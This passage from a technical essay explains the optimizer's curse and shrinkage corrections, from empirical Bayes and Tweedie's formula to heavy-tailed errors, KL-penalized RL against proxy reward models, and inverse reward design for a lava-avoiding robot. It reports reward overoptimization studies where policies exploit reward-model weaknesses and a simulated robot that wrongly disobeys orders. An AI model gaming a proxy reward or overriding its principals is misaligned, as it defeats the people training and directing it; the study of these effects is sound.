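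A designer who knows the noise variance σ² can estimate the prior from the scores alone, a method called empirical Bayes. The average score estimates μ₀. The variance of the scores is τ² + σ² on average, so subtracting σ² leaves an estimate of τ².

A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a numerical example for trying this. Ten boxes of gold coins are each marked with an estimate of their contents. One is marked 50, which is exact. The other nine are marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The error in each of these nine is one roll of a twenty-sided die minus another, so the noise variance is 66.5.

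The nine estimates average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes, so b is about 0.07. The box marked 60 then has a corrected value of 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or about 49.4 coins, so the agent should take the box marked 50. In fact, all nine boxes held 45 coins, so they did not differ. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) applies similar reasoning to tests of website changes, using only the average result and standard error for each version.

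The classic method of this kind is the James–Stein estimator of 1961. It applies to three or more scores with normal errors of equal variance. Each score's distance from a chosen point is multiplied by

1 − (n − 2)σ²/S,

where n is the number of scores and S is the sum of their squared distances from that point. If the true values come from a normal prior centred there, this factor averages exactly b. James and Stein proved something stronger, which is that the total squared error is lower on average than that of the raw scores whatever the true values are. Efron (2010) describes methods like this as learning from the "experience of others". The guarantee covers the total over all the actions, however, and says nothing about the winner in particular. One exceptional action among many ordinary ones can end up with far too low an estimate.

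A more flexible method, Tweedie's formula, does not assume a normal prior. Let m(x) be the density of scores across all actions. Then

posterior mean = x + σ² · (d/dx) log m(x).

The formula follows from a property of normal errors. For an action worth v, the density of scores at x changes at a rate of (v − x)/σ² times the density itself. Averaging over all possible values of v gives

m′(x) = m(x) · (E[v | x] − x)/σ²,

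and rearranging this gives Tweedie's formula. For actions with B's noise, the scores have variance 5, so the slope of log m at a score of 3 is −0.6. Multiplying by σ² = 4 gives a correction of −2.4 and a posterior mean of 0.6, as before. The slope is negative because scores a little below 3 are more common than scores a little above it, so a score of 3 is more likely to be a lower value with a positive error than a higher value with a negative one.

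The formula doesn't contain the prior, so a designer can estimate m from the scores without specifying one. The statistician Herbert Robbins reported the result in 1956, though Hayashi (2025) traces it to work by Dyson in 1926. Bradley Efron revived it in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) for cases where someone has many estimates and wants to know about the top few. Geneticists use it when they search the genome for variants linked to a disease, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes.

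The formula requires normal errors with a known variance. *Tweedie's Formulae and Diffusion Generative Models Beyond Gaussian* (2026) derives a different formula for noise that multiplies the quantity of interest instead of adding to it. The grader's errors of −3, 0 and 3 are not normal, so correcting its scores requires the direct calculation in the first table.

The slope is also hard to estimate in the region where winners lie, because high scores are rare and provide little data on the shape of m there. *Post-selection point and interval estimation of signal sizes in Gaussian samples* (2014) reports the same weakness. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) shows that the resulting error in the posterior mean is σ² times the error in the slope. With B's noise, a slope that is wrong by 0.1 shifts the posterior mean by 0.4, which is two-thirds of B's corrected value. The same paper extends the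 formula so that the correction can depend on known features of each action. A designer could then correct coding answers and poems differently, for example.

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, defend Dennis Lindley's objection to empirical Bayes. The method uses the scores once to fit the prior and again to compute the posterior, and it treats the fitted prior as known, which makes the agent too confident. The three authors find the approximation good when there are many groups and poor when there are few. With the nine boxes, for example, Walters's formula computes the variance by dividing by nine instead of eight, which makes the estimate of τ² negative, so the designer would set it to zero and value all nine boxes at 48.6.

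Polson and colleagues also warn that a smoothed estimate of m may not correspond to any prior. With normal noise, no prior gives a posterior mean that falls as the score rises, so if the fitted curve dips, the estimate must be wrong.

They recommend a hierarchical model, which gives μ₀ and τ their own prior and averages over the values that remain plausible after seeing the scores. Smith and Winkler also use such a model, which shrinks each estimate towards a mixture of the prior mean and the average of all the estimates. The average gets more weight as the number of estimates grows, so the agent can start with a rough guess and rely on it less as scores accumulate.

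### Estimates with no natural reference point

All these methods assume there is a sensible value to shrink towards. Compte and Postlewaite (2012), in *Cautiousness*, doubt that there usually is one. Someone guessing the number of coins in a jar or the amount of oil in a field has no "normal" figure to judge whether the guess is extreme. Ben-Haim similarly asks where Smith and Winkler's probability distributions are supposed to come from.

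Compte and Postlewaite illustrate the problem with a group of people who all look at the same jar and share the same prior. If they have less time to look, their estimates become noisier, so each person shrinks further towards μ₀. People who barely glanced at the jar would therefore report almost identical numbers. Compte and Postlewaite regard this as an artefact of assuming that everyone knows the right prior. They are not satisfied by treating μ₀ as uncertain, because the agent would then need to know the precise distribution of μ₀, which is even less likely.

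Leaving a score uncorrected also assumes something about the prior. To keep 90% of B's distance from the prior mean, an agent needs b = 0.9, which requires τ = 6 when σ = 2. The agent would have to believe that true values commonly differ from the average by six points. Someone who finds that absurd should shrink B's score, even without knowing exactly how far.

Compte and Postlewaite accept that a person whose guess is far above everyone else's has reason to reconsider it. An agent choosing among a hundred scored answers is in that position, since it can compare each score with the others. An agent facing a single action unlike anything it has seen, such as Alice's robot at the edge of the lava, is closer to the person alone with the jar, who has no other guesses for comparison.

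The missing reference point matters more when the estimate is noisier. If μ₀ stays at 0 and τ could be anything from 0.5 to 4, the posterior mean ranges from 0.75 to 1.48 for A, a factor of about two, and from 0.18 to 2.4 for B, the noisier estimate, a factor of more than thirteen.

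## When the correction changes which action is chosen

An agent needs only the order of the posterior means to choose well. If every action has the same prior and every score has independent normal noise of the same size, the correction keeps the order of the raw scores. With μ₀ = 0 and b = 0.5, scores of 3.5, 3 and 1 become 1.75, 1.5 and 0.5. The same action ranks first for any b above zero, so a designer who is badly wrong about b still makes the right choice, even though the forecast of its value is bad.

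The order also stays the same if the shared prior is not normal. With normal noise, the posterior mean rises with the score at a rate equal to the posterior variance divided by σ², which is never negative. Gu and Koenker (2023), in *Invidious Comparisons*, cite a 1950 proof by the statistician Bahadur that needs no prior. He showed that for independent normal estimates with equal variance, choosing the highest is the best rule among those that treat all options alike, whatever the true values are. A more cautious rule that spreads the choice over several options when a test cannot tell them apart is therefore not an improvement.

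### Unequal noise

In the earlier example, the familiar action A scored 1.5 and the unfamiliar action B scored 3. Their posterior means were 1.2 and 0.6, so the correction changed the choice from B to A. The agent keeps 80% of A's score but only 20% of B's, so B has to score more than four times as much as A to be chosen, which here means more than 6.

If one action of each kind is drawn at random from the same prior, the action with the higher raw score has the lower posterior mean 20% of the time. Choosing by raw score gives an average true value of 0.32, and choosing by posterior mean gives 0.40.

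The difference grows as the agent searches over more actions, because actions with noisy scores take most of the highest ranks. Among fifty actions like A and fifty like B, the highest score averages 2.51 for the familiar actions and 5.03 for the unfamiliar ones, so an agent that ranks by raw score will nearly always take an unfamiliar action. But the highest-scoring familiar action is worth 2.01 on average, while the highest-scoring unfamiliar action is worth only 1.01.

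The reversal depends on the agent wanting the highest average value. Gu and Koenker study the different goal of finding the top few per cent of a population, and they consider ranking options by the probability that each one belongs there. That ranking agrees with the ranking by posterior mean when the noise is normal and equal across options, but it may not when the noise is unequal. A has a 3.7% chance of a true value above 2, which would put it in the top 2.3% of the prior, while B has a 5.9% chance. An agent that only cared about finding an exceptional action would therefore choose B even after a full correction.

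### A fallback of known value

Shrinkage can change the decision even when it doesn't change the ranking, because the agent may have an option outside the ranking. Suppose the best candidate scores 2, with μ₀ = 0 and b = 0.5, and the agent also has a fallback that is certainly worth 1.3. The candidate's raw score is higher than 1.3, but its posterior mean is 1.0, so the agent expects to do better with the fallback.

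For a fallback worth f, the candidate is the better choice only if its score exceeds

μ₀ + (f − μ₀)/b,

which is 2.6 here. If the agent searches ten candidates with τ = σ = 1, the highest score is above 1.3 in 86% of searches but above 2.6 in only 29%. An agent that trusts raw scores therefore gives up the fallback about three times as often as it should.

The correction can also make an agent more willing to act. A candidate that scored −1 has a posterior mean of −0.5. If the fallback is certainly worth −0.7, the agent would choose the fallback based on the raw score but the candidate based on the corrected estimate.

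This comparison needs an accurate b, unlike a ranking of equally noisy candidates. If b were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same score of 2 would be worth 1.4 and the candidate would win.

### Different priors for different classes

Actions may come from populations with different averages. Suppose routine actions have a prior mean of 1 and experimental ones 0, with τ = σ = 1 for both. A routine action that scored 2 has a posterior mean of 1.5. An experimental action that scored 2.6 has a posterior mean of 1.3, so the agent should choose the routine action even though its score is lower and both scores are equally noisy.

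The spread of true values also matters. B lost to A because an action worth 3 was very rare under a prior with τ = 1. If B came from a class with τ = 4, the agent would keep 80% of B's score and value it at 2.4, twice as much as A. The discount depends on the ratio of σ to τ, so a class of actions that is hard to assess needs no extra discount if its true values vary proportionately more.

A designer therefore has to decide which class an action belongs to, and that decision can change which action is chosen. The action that scored 2.6 would be worth 1.8 if the designer had classed it as routine, enough to beat a fallback worth 1.5. Choosing the class after seeing the score would reintroduce selection bias, since the designer could pick whichever class made a favoured action look best.

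### Errors that candidates share

Errors that all candidates share don't change their ranking, as with the oil-field plans that rested on the same guess, but they can change whether a candidate looks better than a fallback of known value. Suppose two options are both worth 5 and the fallback is worth 6. A shared error makes both estimates 3 points too high half the time and 3 points too low the other half. When both estimates are 2, the agent takes the fallback. When both are 8, it takes one of the options and receives 5, which is 3 points less than it expected and 1 point less than the fallback. The agent rejects the fallback only when the shared error is positive, so it selects for that error just as ranking candidates selects for their individual errors.

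To correct a shared error, the agent has to separate it from shared value. Suppose a hundred answers to one prompt have an average score of 2, and the prior mean is 0. The prompt may be easy, or the reward model may overrate every answer to it. If the shared value and the shared error have equal variances, the agent should attribute about 1 point to each.

Now suppose the best answer scores 4 and b is 0.5 for differences between answers to the same prompt. The answer's posterior mean is about 1 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 2. An agent that ignored the shared error would estimate 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 3 and wrongly prefer the answer to a fallback worth 2.5. It would still rank the hundred answers in the same order as an agent that accounted for the error.

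The correction can change the ranking when only some candidates share an error. For example, the reward that favoured goblins gave a bonus to every answer that mentioned them. Suppose many such answers average 2, many others average 0, and the prior mean is 0. The designer believes that only a fifth of a group's distance from the prior mean is real, and that half of an answer's distance from its group's average is real (b = 0.5). A goblin answer that scored 3 is then worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. A plain answer that scored 2.5 is worth 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, so the designer should choose it.

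### Heavy-tailed errors

In all the examples with normal distributions, a higher score for the same action meant a higher posterior mean. That can fail when the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case. Its density at an error of x is 1/(π(1 + x²)), so an error of 10 is about a hundredth as likely as an error near zero. For a standard normal distribution, the ratio is e^−50.

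The table gives posterior means for three combinations of true-value and error distributions. Every distribution is centred on zero, and the errors are independent of the true values. The normal distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and the Cauchy distributions have a scale of 1.

| Score | Normal values, normal errors | Normal values, Cauchy errors | Cauchy values, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
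| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.44 | 4.56 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 9.80 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 19.90 |

With normally distributed values and Cauchy errors, the posterior mean rises to about 0.75 and then falls as the score increases. An action that scores 10 therefore has a lower expected value than one that scores 1. A true value of 10 is almost impossible under the prior, while an error of 10 is only unusual, so the agent attributes nearly all of the score to error and its estimate ends up close to the prior mean.

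A mirror image of Tweedie's formula gives the rate of the fall. The original formula requires normal noise and allows any prior. Exchanging the two roles gives, for a standard normal prior and any independent noise,

posterior mean = −(d/dx) log m(x),

where m is again the density of the scores. For large x, nearly all of that density comes from the errors, so m(x) is close to 1/(πx²). The slope of its logarithm is −2/x, and the posterior mean is therefore about 2/x.

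Among a hundred such candidates, the highest score is above 46 about half the time, but an action that scored 46 has a posterior mean of only 0.04. An agent that chose by posterior mean would pick the candidate with the score closest to 2.5. About six of the hundred candidates score within half a point of that, and their true values average about 0.75. The Cauchy distribution has no mean, and with two or more candidates the expected highest raw score is infinite.

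El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same effect through the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring options. They find that this correlation turns negative if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values. As a rough rule, they suggest that keeping less than a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can then be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation over all options. This limit is 14% at ρ = 0.99, and lowering it to 1% would take ρ = 0.99995. With normal errors, their limit at ρ = 0.99 is about one option in fifty billion.

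### When true values are heavy-tailed too

An exceptional score is more believable when some actions are exceptionally good. In the last column of the table, true values follow a Cauchy distribution and errors follow a normal one. The agent subtracts 0.45 from a score of 1 but only 0.20 from a score of 10, because a score of 10 is much more likely to come from a large true value than from a large error. The correction doesn't change the ranking, because the errors have the same normal distribution for every action.

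Some practical models indirectly assume a heavy-tailed prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* multiplies the prior variance by a separate factor for each experiment and puts an inverse-gamma distribution on those factors. Averaging over the factors turns the normal prior into a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, so the model shrinks modest results strongly and outstanding ones much less.

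If values and errors are both heavy-tailed, the result depends on which tail is thicker. When both are Cauchy with the same scale, they are interchangeable, so the posterior mean is exactly half the score. Actions with a score of 10 are then worth 5 on average, but each one is probably worth close to 0 or close to 10.

A designer rarely has enough extreme outcomes to tell these cases apart. The posterior mean for a score of 10 is 0.2 in one column and 9.8 in another, but both columns imply the same distribution of scores, because each score is the sum of one normal and one Cauchy quantity. The designer couldn't tell which column applies from any number of scores alone, and would have to check the true value of some high-scoring actions.

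### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning usually does not pick one answer from a list. It adjusts a policy, which for a language model is the probability of giving each possible answer, and often charges the policy for departing from a reference policy π₀. The usual objective is

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀), with KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Here U is the proxy reward, β sets the size of the penalty, and the sum runs over all answers y. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows the more they differ.

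Under this objective, even uniform shrinkage changes behaviour. Multiplying every reward by b = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling β, so the trained policy stays closer to the reference even though the ranking of the answers doesn't change.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty may not protect against errors in the reward if the errors are heavy-tailed. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, other policies can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

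The proof constructs such a policy by moving a little probability onto answers with very high scores. Suppose that under the reference policy the score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Raising the total probability of scores above 1,000 to 0.5% adds about 7.5 points to the average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.07. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 0.0005% adds the same 7.5 points with a divergence of about 0.00014. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, any policy that raised the average by 7.5 would have a divergence of at least 28.

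When the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference cannot increase it much. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward stays at the level of the reference policy. But Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors and true rewards are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero makes the best policy's true reward grow without limit.

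They proved similar results for an agent that accepts any option scoring above a threshold. When errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, and true values have lighter tails, raising the threshold brings the average true value of the accepted options back to the average for all options. The Cauchy column shows the same pattern.

The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence is more likely to grow than vanish in ordinary training, and the reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They also point out that a bounded reward would prevent the problem. The posterior mean in the Cauchy example is such a reward, since it never exceeds about 0.75. Capping the score is cruder because it treats all scores above the cap as equally good. When the true reward is heavy-tailed, capping can also do harm, for example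 by making a trading agent ignore the largest gains and losses.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested the prediction in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* by training a language model of 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model. To make the scores heavy-tailed, they raised the absolute value of each one to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the order of the answers, so best-of-N sampling would pick the same ones. The change does affect training, which responds to average reward, because a few enormous scores can dominate the average.

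With a KL penalty, the transformed proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference. The score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for the true reward, rose at first and then collapsed. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes the policy more for making a rare answer much more likely. With this penalty, the stronger model's score usually rose and then levelled off.

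A second experiment used a model trained to find token sequences that a fixed reward model overrated, including nonsensical text. The heavy tails now came from the reward model's weaknesses. A separate reward model's score again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, and levelled off under the Rényi penalties. Both experiments measured success with another reward model, so they support the predicted mechanism but don't directly measure what people would think of the answers.

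Best-of-N sampling is less vulnerable to the construction in the proof because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most N. Zhang and colleagues show that its average proxy reward grows no faster than a power of log N for a family of heavy-tailed distributions that excludes power laws such as the Cauchy. This bound does not guarantee that the chosen answer is any good.

### Errors that depend on the true value

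The results for light-tailed errors are reassuring only if the errors are independent of the true values. Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate this assumption, and they give a counterexample showing that it is not enough for light-tailed errors to average zero at every true value. In their example, true values are standard normal. Scores are exact for actions worth less than −1 or more than 1, and the other scores have normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4.

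Very high scores nevertheless come almost entirely from mediocre actions. An action worth 6 is so rare that a score of 6 is much more likely to be a large error on an action worth less than 1. The paper states that the average true value above a rising threshold tends to 0. A direct calculation gives 1 instead, because an action worth nearly 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold. Either way, the average stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent.

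Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the dependent case for normal distributions. If c is the covariance between true value and error, the fraction of a high score's distance from the prior mean that reflects true value becomes

(τ² + c)/(τ² + σ² + 2c).

They assume that true values vary more than errors, which keeps this fraction positive and preserves the ranking. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. With τ = 1, σ = 2 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so the agent should prefer the action with the lowest score. A designer could detect this by evaluating a random sample of actions, because the score would be negatively correlated with the true value across all actions.

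Dependence between errors and true values can be harder to detect when it does damage only at the extremes. In another of their examples, true values are never below zero and average 1, and actions with low true values are the most likely to have enormous positive errors. As the agent demands higher scores, the average true value of the actions it accepts falls to zero, the worst possible. If the errors were independent of the true values, that average would fall only to 1, the average over all actions.

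The true reward can also fall when every reward is bounded. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents in small simulated environments on proxies that mixed the true reward with an unrelated one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward began to fall once optimization became strong enough. A policy can often improve on both rewards at first, but when it reaches the limit of what the environment allows in that direction, raising the proxy further may require giving up some true reward. Correcting each score for random noise would not remove this conflict.

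| Condition | Effect on the forecast | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same prior, equal independent normal noise | High scores fall and low ones rise | None among the candidates |
| Fallback of known value | Same as above | The fallback may win, or lose, where raw scores say otherwise |
| Unequal noise | Noisier scores move further | A lower but more reliable score may win |
| Different priors | Each score moves towards its own class's mean | A lower score from a better class may win |
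| Error shared by all candidates | All estimates shift together | None among the candidates, but the fallback may win |
| Heavy-tailed independent errors, normal values | Extreme scores return almost to the prior mean | A moderate score may beat an extreme one |
| Heavy-tailed values, equal independent normal noise | Extreme scores barely change | None among the candidates |
| Errors that depend on true value | Varies with the form of dependence | The ranking may change or even reverse |

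## Using the correction when the reward function is uncertain

The corrections so far dealt with scores attached to separate actions. A robot that plans a route usually works from a reward function instead, a rule that gives a value to every situation the robot might meet. One mistake in the rule changes the value of many routes at once. In the simplest case, each route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and its reward is the weighted sum

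r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ),

where w lists the points awarded per unit of each feature. Uncertainty about the reward is then uncertainty about w, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior over whole reward functions.

### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out how to get such a posterior from a reward a designer has written. They assume a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that fills a warehouse with mock living rooms and adjusts a household robot's reward until the robot behaves well there. The finished reward is good evidence about what the company wants in rooms like those, but weak evidence about anything the warehouse left out.

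Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and M̃ the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. If the true weights are w, that behaviour is worth w · φ̃, and the probability of the designer writing w̃ is

P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

The number β measures how good the designer is at her job. At zero she writes rewards at random, and at very high values she nearly always writes one that produces the best behaviour. Z(w) is the sum (or integral) of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior:

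P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass. The dirt path is worth 1 point more than the grass if grass is harmful, and 1 point less if grass is harmless, because the route across the grass is shorter. With β = 2, Alice writes the dirt-path reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, if grass is harmful, and 12% if it is harmless. A robot that started with even odds and then received the dirt-path reward should be 88% confident that grass is harmful.

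The formula confirms the earlier point that Alice's reward is no evidence about lava. No route in training crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every reward she could have written, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior.

Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires working out how a robot would behave under a different reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of the possible rewards and solves the planning problem for each. The other sums over routes instead of rewards, which amounts to treating the designer as having given β demonstrations with average features φ̃ and inferring the reward from those.

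### The lava case under three rules

Suppose reaching the target adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses two squares of lava, so it is worth 4 + 2L, where L is the unknown lava weight. A detour takes 10 steps and is worth 0. Alice's written reward gives lava a weight of zero. The robot's prior puts equal probability on L = −10, L = 0 and L = 10.

| Rule | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
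|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the proxy reward | 4 | 0 | Direct |
| Maximize posterior expected reward | 4 | 0 | Direct |
| Maximize the worst case | −16 | 0 | Detour |

The expected-value robot crosses the lava even though it accounts for having no information about it. Its prior makes lava as likely to be treasure as a hazard, and the two possibilities cancel. In the single-score terms, the proxy's lava weight is pure noise, so b = 0 and the posterior mean equals the prior mean. That mean is zero, the same weight Alice wrote, so the selection-bias correction is also zero. The whole 20-point discount on the direct route therefore comes from the worst-case rule.

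The correction does more when the proxy gives unseen terrain an arbitrary weight, as a badly generalizing terrain detector might. If ten unseen terrains have independent, normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 1, the highest weight averages 1.54, and a robot that optimizes the uncorrected proxy will go out of its way to reach that terrain. The expected-value robot replaces all ten weights with the prior mean, so it no longer seeks out that terrain, but it has no reason to avoid it either.

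The expected-value robot takes the detour only if the prior mean of L is below −2, because the detour loses 4 extra points to avoid two squares of lava. If L is either −10 or 0, the probability of −10 has to exceed 20%. If L is either −1,000 or 0, a probability of −1,000 above 0.2% is enough. A designer could defend such a prior with records of how untested terrain turned out in earlier deployments. The robot would then avoid lava because unfamiliar terrain is bad on average, without any aversion to uncertainty.

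An expected-value robot also has a reason to ask. Under the original prior, a robot that learned L before choosing would take the detour when L = −10 and the direct route otherwise, averaging 9.3 points. It averages 4 without the answer, so it should be willing to give up as many as 5.3 points to consult Alice. The worst-case robot avoids the hazard but also misses the treasure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would avoid "a giant pot of gold", and they expect that it would be better to use the posterior to ask the designer questions.

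### What the experiments tested

Their own planner applies the worst-case rule to a set of weights drawn from the posterior. They rejected maximizing expected reward because it is the same as planning with the posterior's mean weights, which discards the information about uncertainty.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the planner on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The robot that planned for the worst case took routes that touched lava less often than those of a robot that trusted the proxy. It avoided lava reliably when the features labelled each terrain directly, and it also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava label. Both robots did worse when they relied on a terrain classifier that had never seen lava and could label it as the target.

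The paper does not state the prior P(w) behind these results or compare its robot with one that maximizes posterior expected reward. The experiments therefore support combining a reward posterior with a worst-case rule, but they do not show how much of the benefit came from the posterior alone. If the prior were centred on zero, averaging over the posterior would have helped in the side-effect test only by removing arbitrary weights.

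Another of their tests is more favourable to averaging. The robot has two terrain sensors that always agree in training. In the test, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and grass is worth nothing. Training fixes only the sum of the two sensors' target weights, at 10. A proxy that puts all 10 points on the sensor that reads lava as the target values the lava at 10. If the two weights have the same independent prior, each has a posterior mean of 5, so the expected-value robot values the lava at 5 and the real target at 10. It goes to the real target unless getting there loses at least 5 more points than getting to the lava. Averaging helps here because Alice's reward carries some information about the new situation.

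Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, planned with the posterior mean. They asked people to write a separate reward for each of several environments, then multiplied the likelihoods to get one posterior. Across a grid-world study and a robot-arm study, this took people 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments, and the resulting plans had 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. These results show that planning with posterior expected reward can work well when, unlike in the lava case, the training environments together cover the relevant features.

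### Exact and approximate posteriors

The earlier proof that a Bayesian agent expects no disappointment also applies when the agent is uncertain about a whole reward function, because the evidence still determines its choice, which is now a plan instead of a single action. If the posterior is exact, there is therefore no optimizer's curse to correct, no matter how many plans the agent compared.

This also holds for the robot that walks into lava. If unseen terrain were good as often as bad, its forecast of 4 points for the direct route would be right on average. People who find its behaviour foolish are objecting to that prior. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be among the hypotheses. Hadfield-Menell described simulations on AXRP in which a robot decided whether to follow a person's orders, but its hypotheses left out some of the features the person cared about. With enough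 features missing, the robot could be confidently wrong and disobey from the first round.

People rarely have an exact posterior, and the optimizer's curse returns with the shortcuts they use instead. One shortcut is to plan for the single most probable reward function. Suppose L is 0 with probability 70% and −10 with probability 30%. The robot plans as if L were 0, so it values the direct route at 4 and takes it. The route is worth −2 on average, so the expected disappointment is 6 points. This shortcut can also undervalue a route, for example one with a small chance of treasure, but a robot that picks the route with the highest value tends to pick one that is overvalued. With a normal posterior, the most probable value equals the mean, so the problem disappears.

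Another shortcut is to draw K reward functions from the posterior and plan for their average. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of K, but the robot still selects for it. Suppose 100 routes all have a posterior mean of zero, and their values vary independently over the posterior with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen route is then overestimated by 2.51/√K on average:

| Sampled rewards K | Expected disappointment |
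|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 |

Routes that share features also share errors, which limits the overestimate. If d weights are uncertain, each with standard deviation s, and every route's feature vector has length at most 1, the average overestimate from K independent samples is at most s√(d/K), however many routes there are. With 50 features and 2,000 samples, that is 0.16s. Many samplers produce correlated draws, which give less precise estimates than the same number of independent ones. As with sample splitting, the robot can get an unbiased forecast for its chosen route by valuing it again with fresh samples.

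Detecting rare disasters takes more samples than these averages suggest. Suppose L is −100 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. The direct route is worth −6 on average, so the robot should take the detour. With ten samples, there is a 60% chance that none includes the −100, in which case the robot crosses the lava expecting 4 points. A worst-case planner that uses the same samples makes the same mistake. With 40 samples, the chance of missing the −100 falls to 13%.

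The number of samples also determines how cautious a worst-case planner is. If L has a normal posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the planner takes the detour when at least one sample is below −2. This happens 21% of the time with 10 samples and 90% of the time with 100. Drawing more samples, for instance on a faster computer, therefore makes the robot more pessimistic even if nobody intended that.

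Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced a related problem. Their planner could find the worst sample for a whole route or for each step separately. Suppose a route crosses one square each of two unseen terrains. One sample values them at −5 and 5, and another values them at 5 and −5. The route is worth 0 under both samples, but taking the lowest value at each step gives −10. The step-by-step version was much more reliable at avoiding lava. They suspect this was because it needs only one sample with a low value for each terrain, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample with low values for all of them. If so, the extra pessimism partly made up for a poor approximation of the posterior.

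### Worst-case planning needs a baseline

Adding a constant to a reward function does not change which route it favours, provided that the constant applies to every route. Evidence about behaviour therefore cannot reveal the constant. An expected-value agent does not need it, but a worst-case agent does. In this example, two reward hypotheses are equally likely, and the last two rows add 5 points to both routes under hypothesis 2:

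| Route | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| South | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| North, after adding 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| South, after adding 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

North's average is half a point higher both times. The worst-case rule chooses South the first time and North the second, although each hypothesis ranks the routes the same way both times.

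To avoid this, the designer has to choose a baseline and measure every route against it. If South is the baseline, it is worth 0 under both hypotheses, while North is worth 3 under one and −2 under the other, so the worst-case agent chooses South. If North is the baseline instead, the agent chooses North. With two routes, the agent chooses the baseline unless the other route is better under every hypothesis. In the lava example, the detour was worth 0 whatever L was, so it was the baseline even though nobody had chosen it as one.

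Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines. Setting the starting state's features to zero makes a very uncertain robot tend to stay where it is. Using the average features from training makes it try to repeat what it would have done there. The third baseline subtracts

c(w) = log ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ

from each route's reward, which roughly adjusts for how much reward is available under w. The training features worked best in their preliminary test, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expected the best choice to vary with the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features among the ways to plan with such a posterior.

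Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, show that the baseline can decide whether a robot enters unfamiliar terrain. They object to pure worst-case planning, since a vacuum cleaner should not treat every new patch of red floor as lava, although a car should be wary of a strange object on the road. Their planner maximizes

λ · E[ψ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ψ],

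where ψ is the plan's performance, and CVaR (conditional value at risk) is its average over a fixed share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. At λ = 1 the planner maximizes expected value, and at λ = 0 it considers only the bad cases. For a normal lava weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the worst 5% average −2.06. More samples make that figure more accurate without making it steadily lower.

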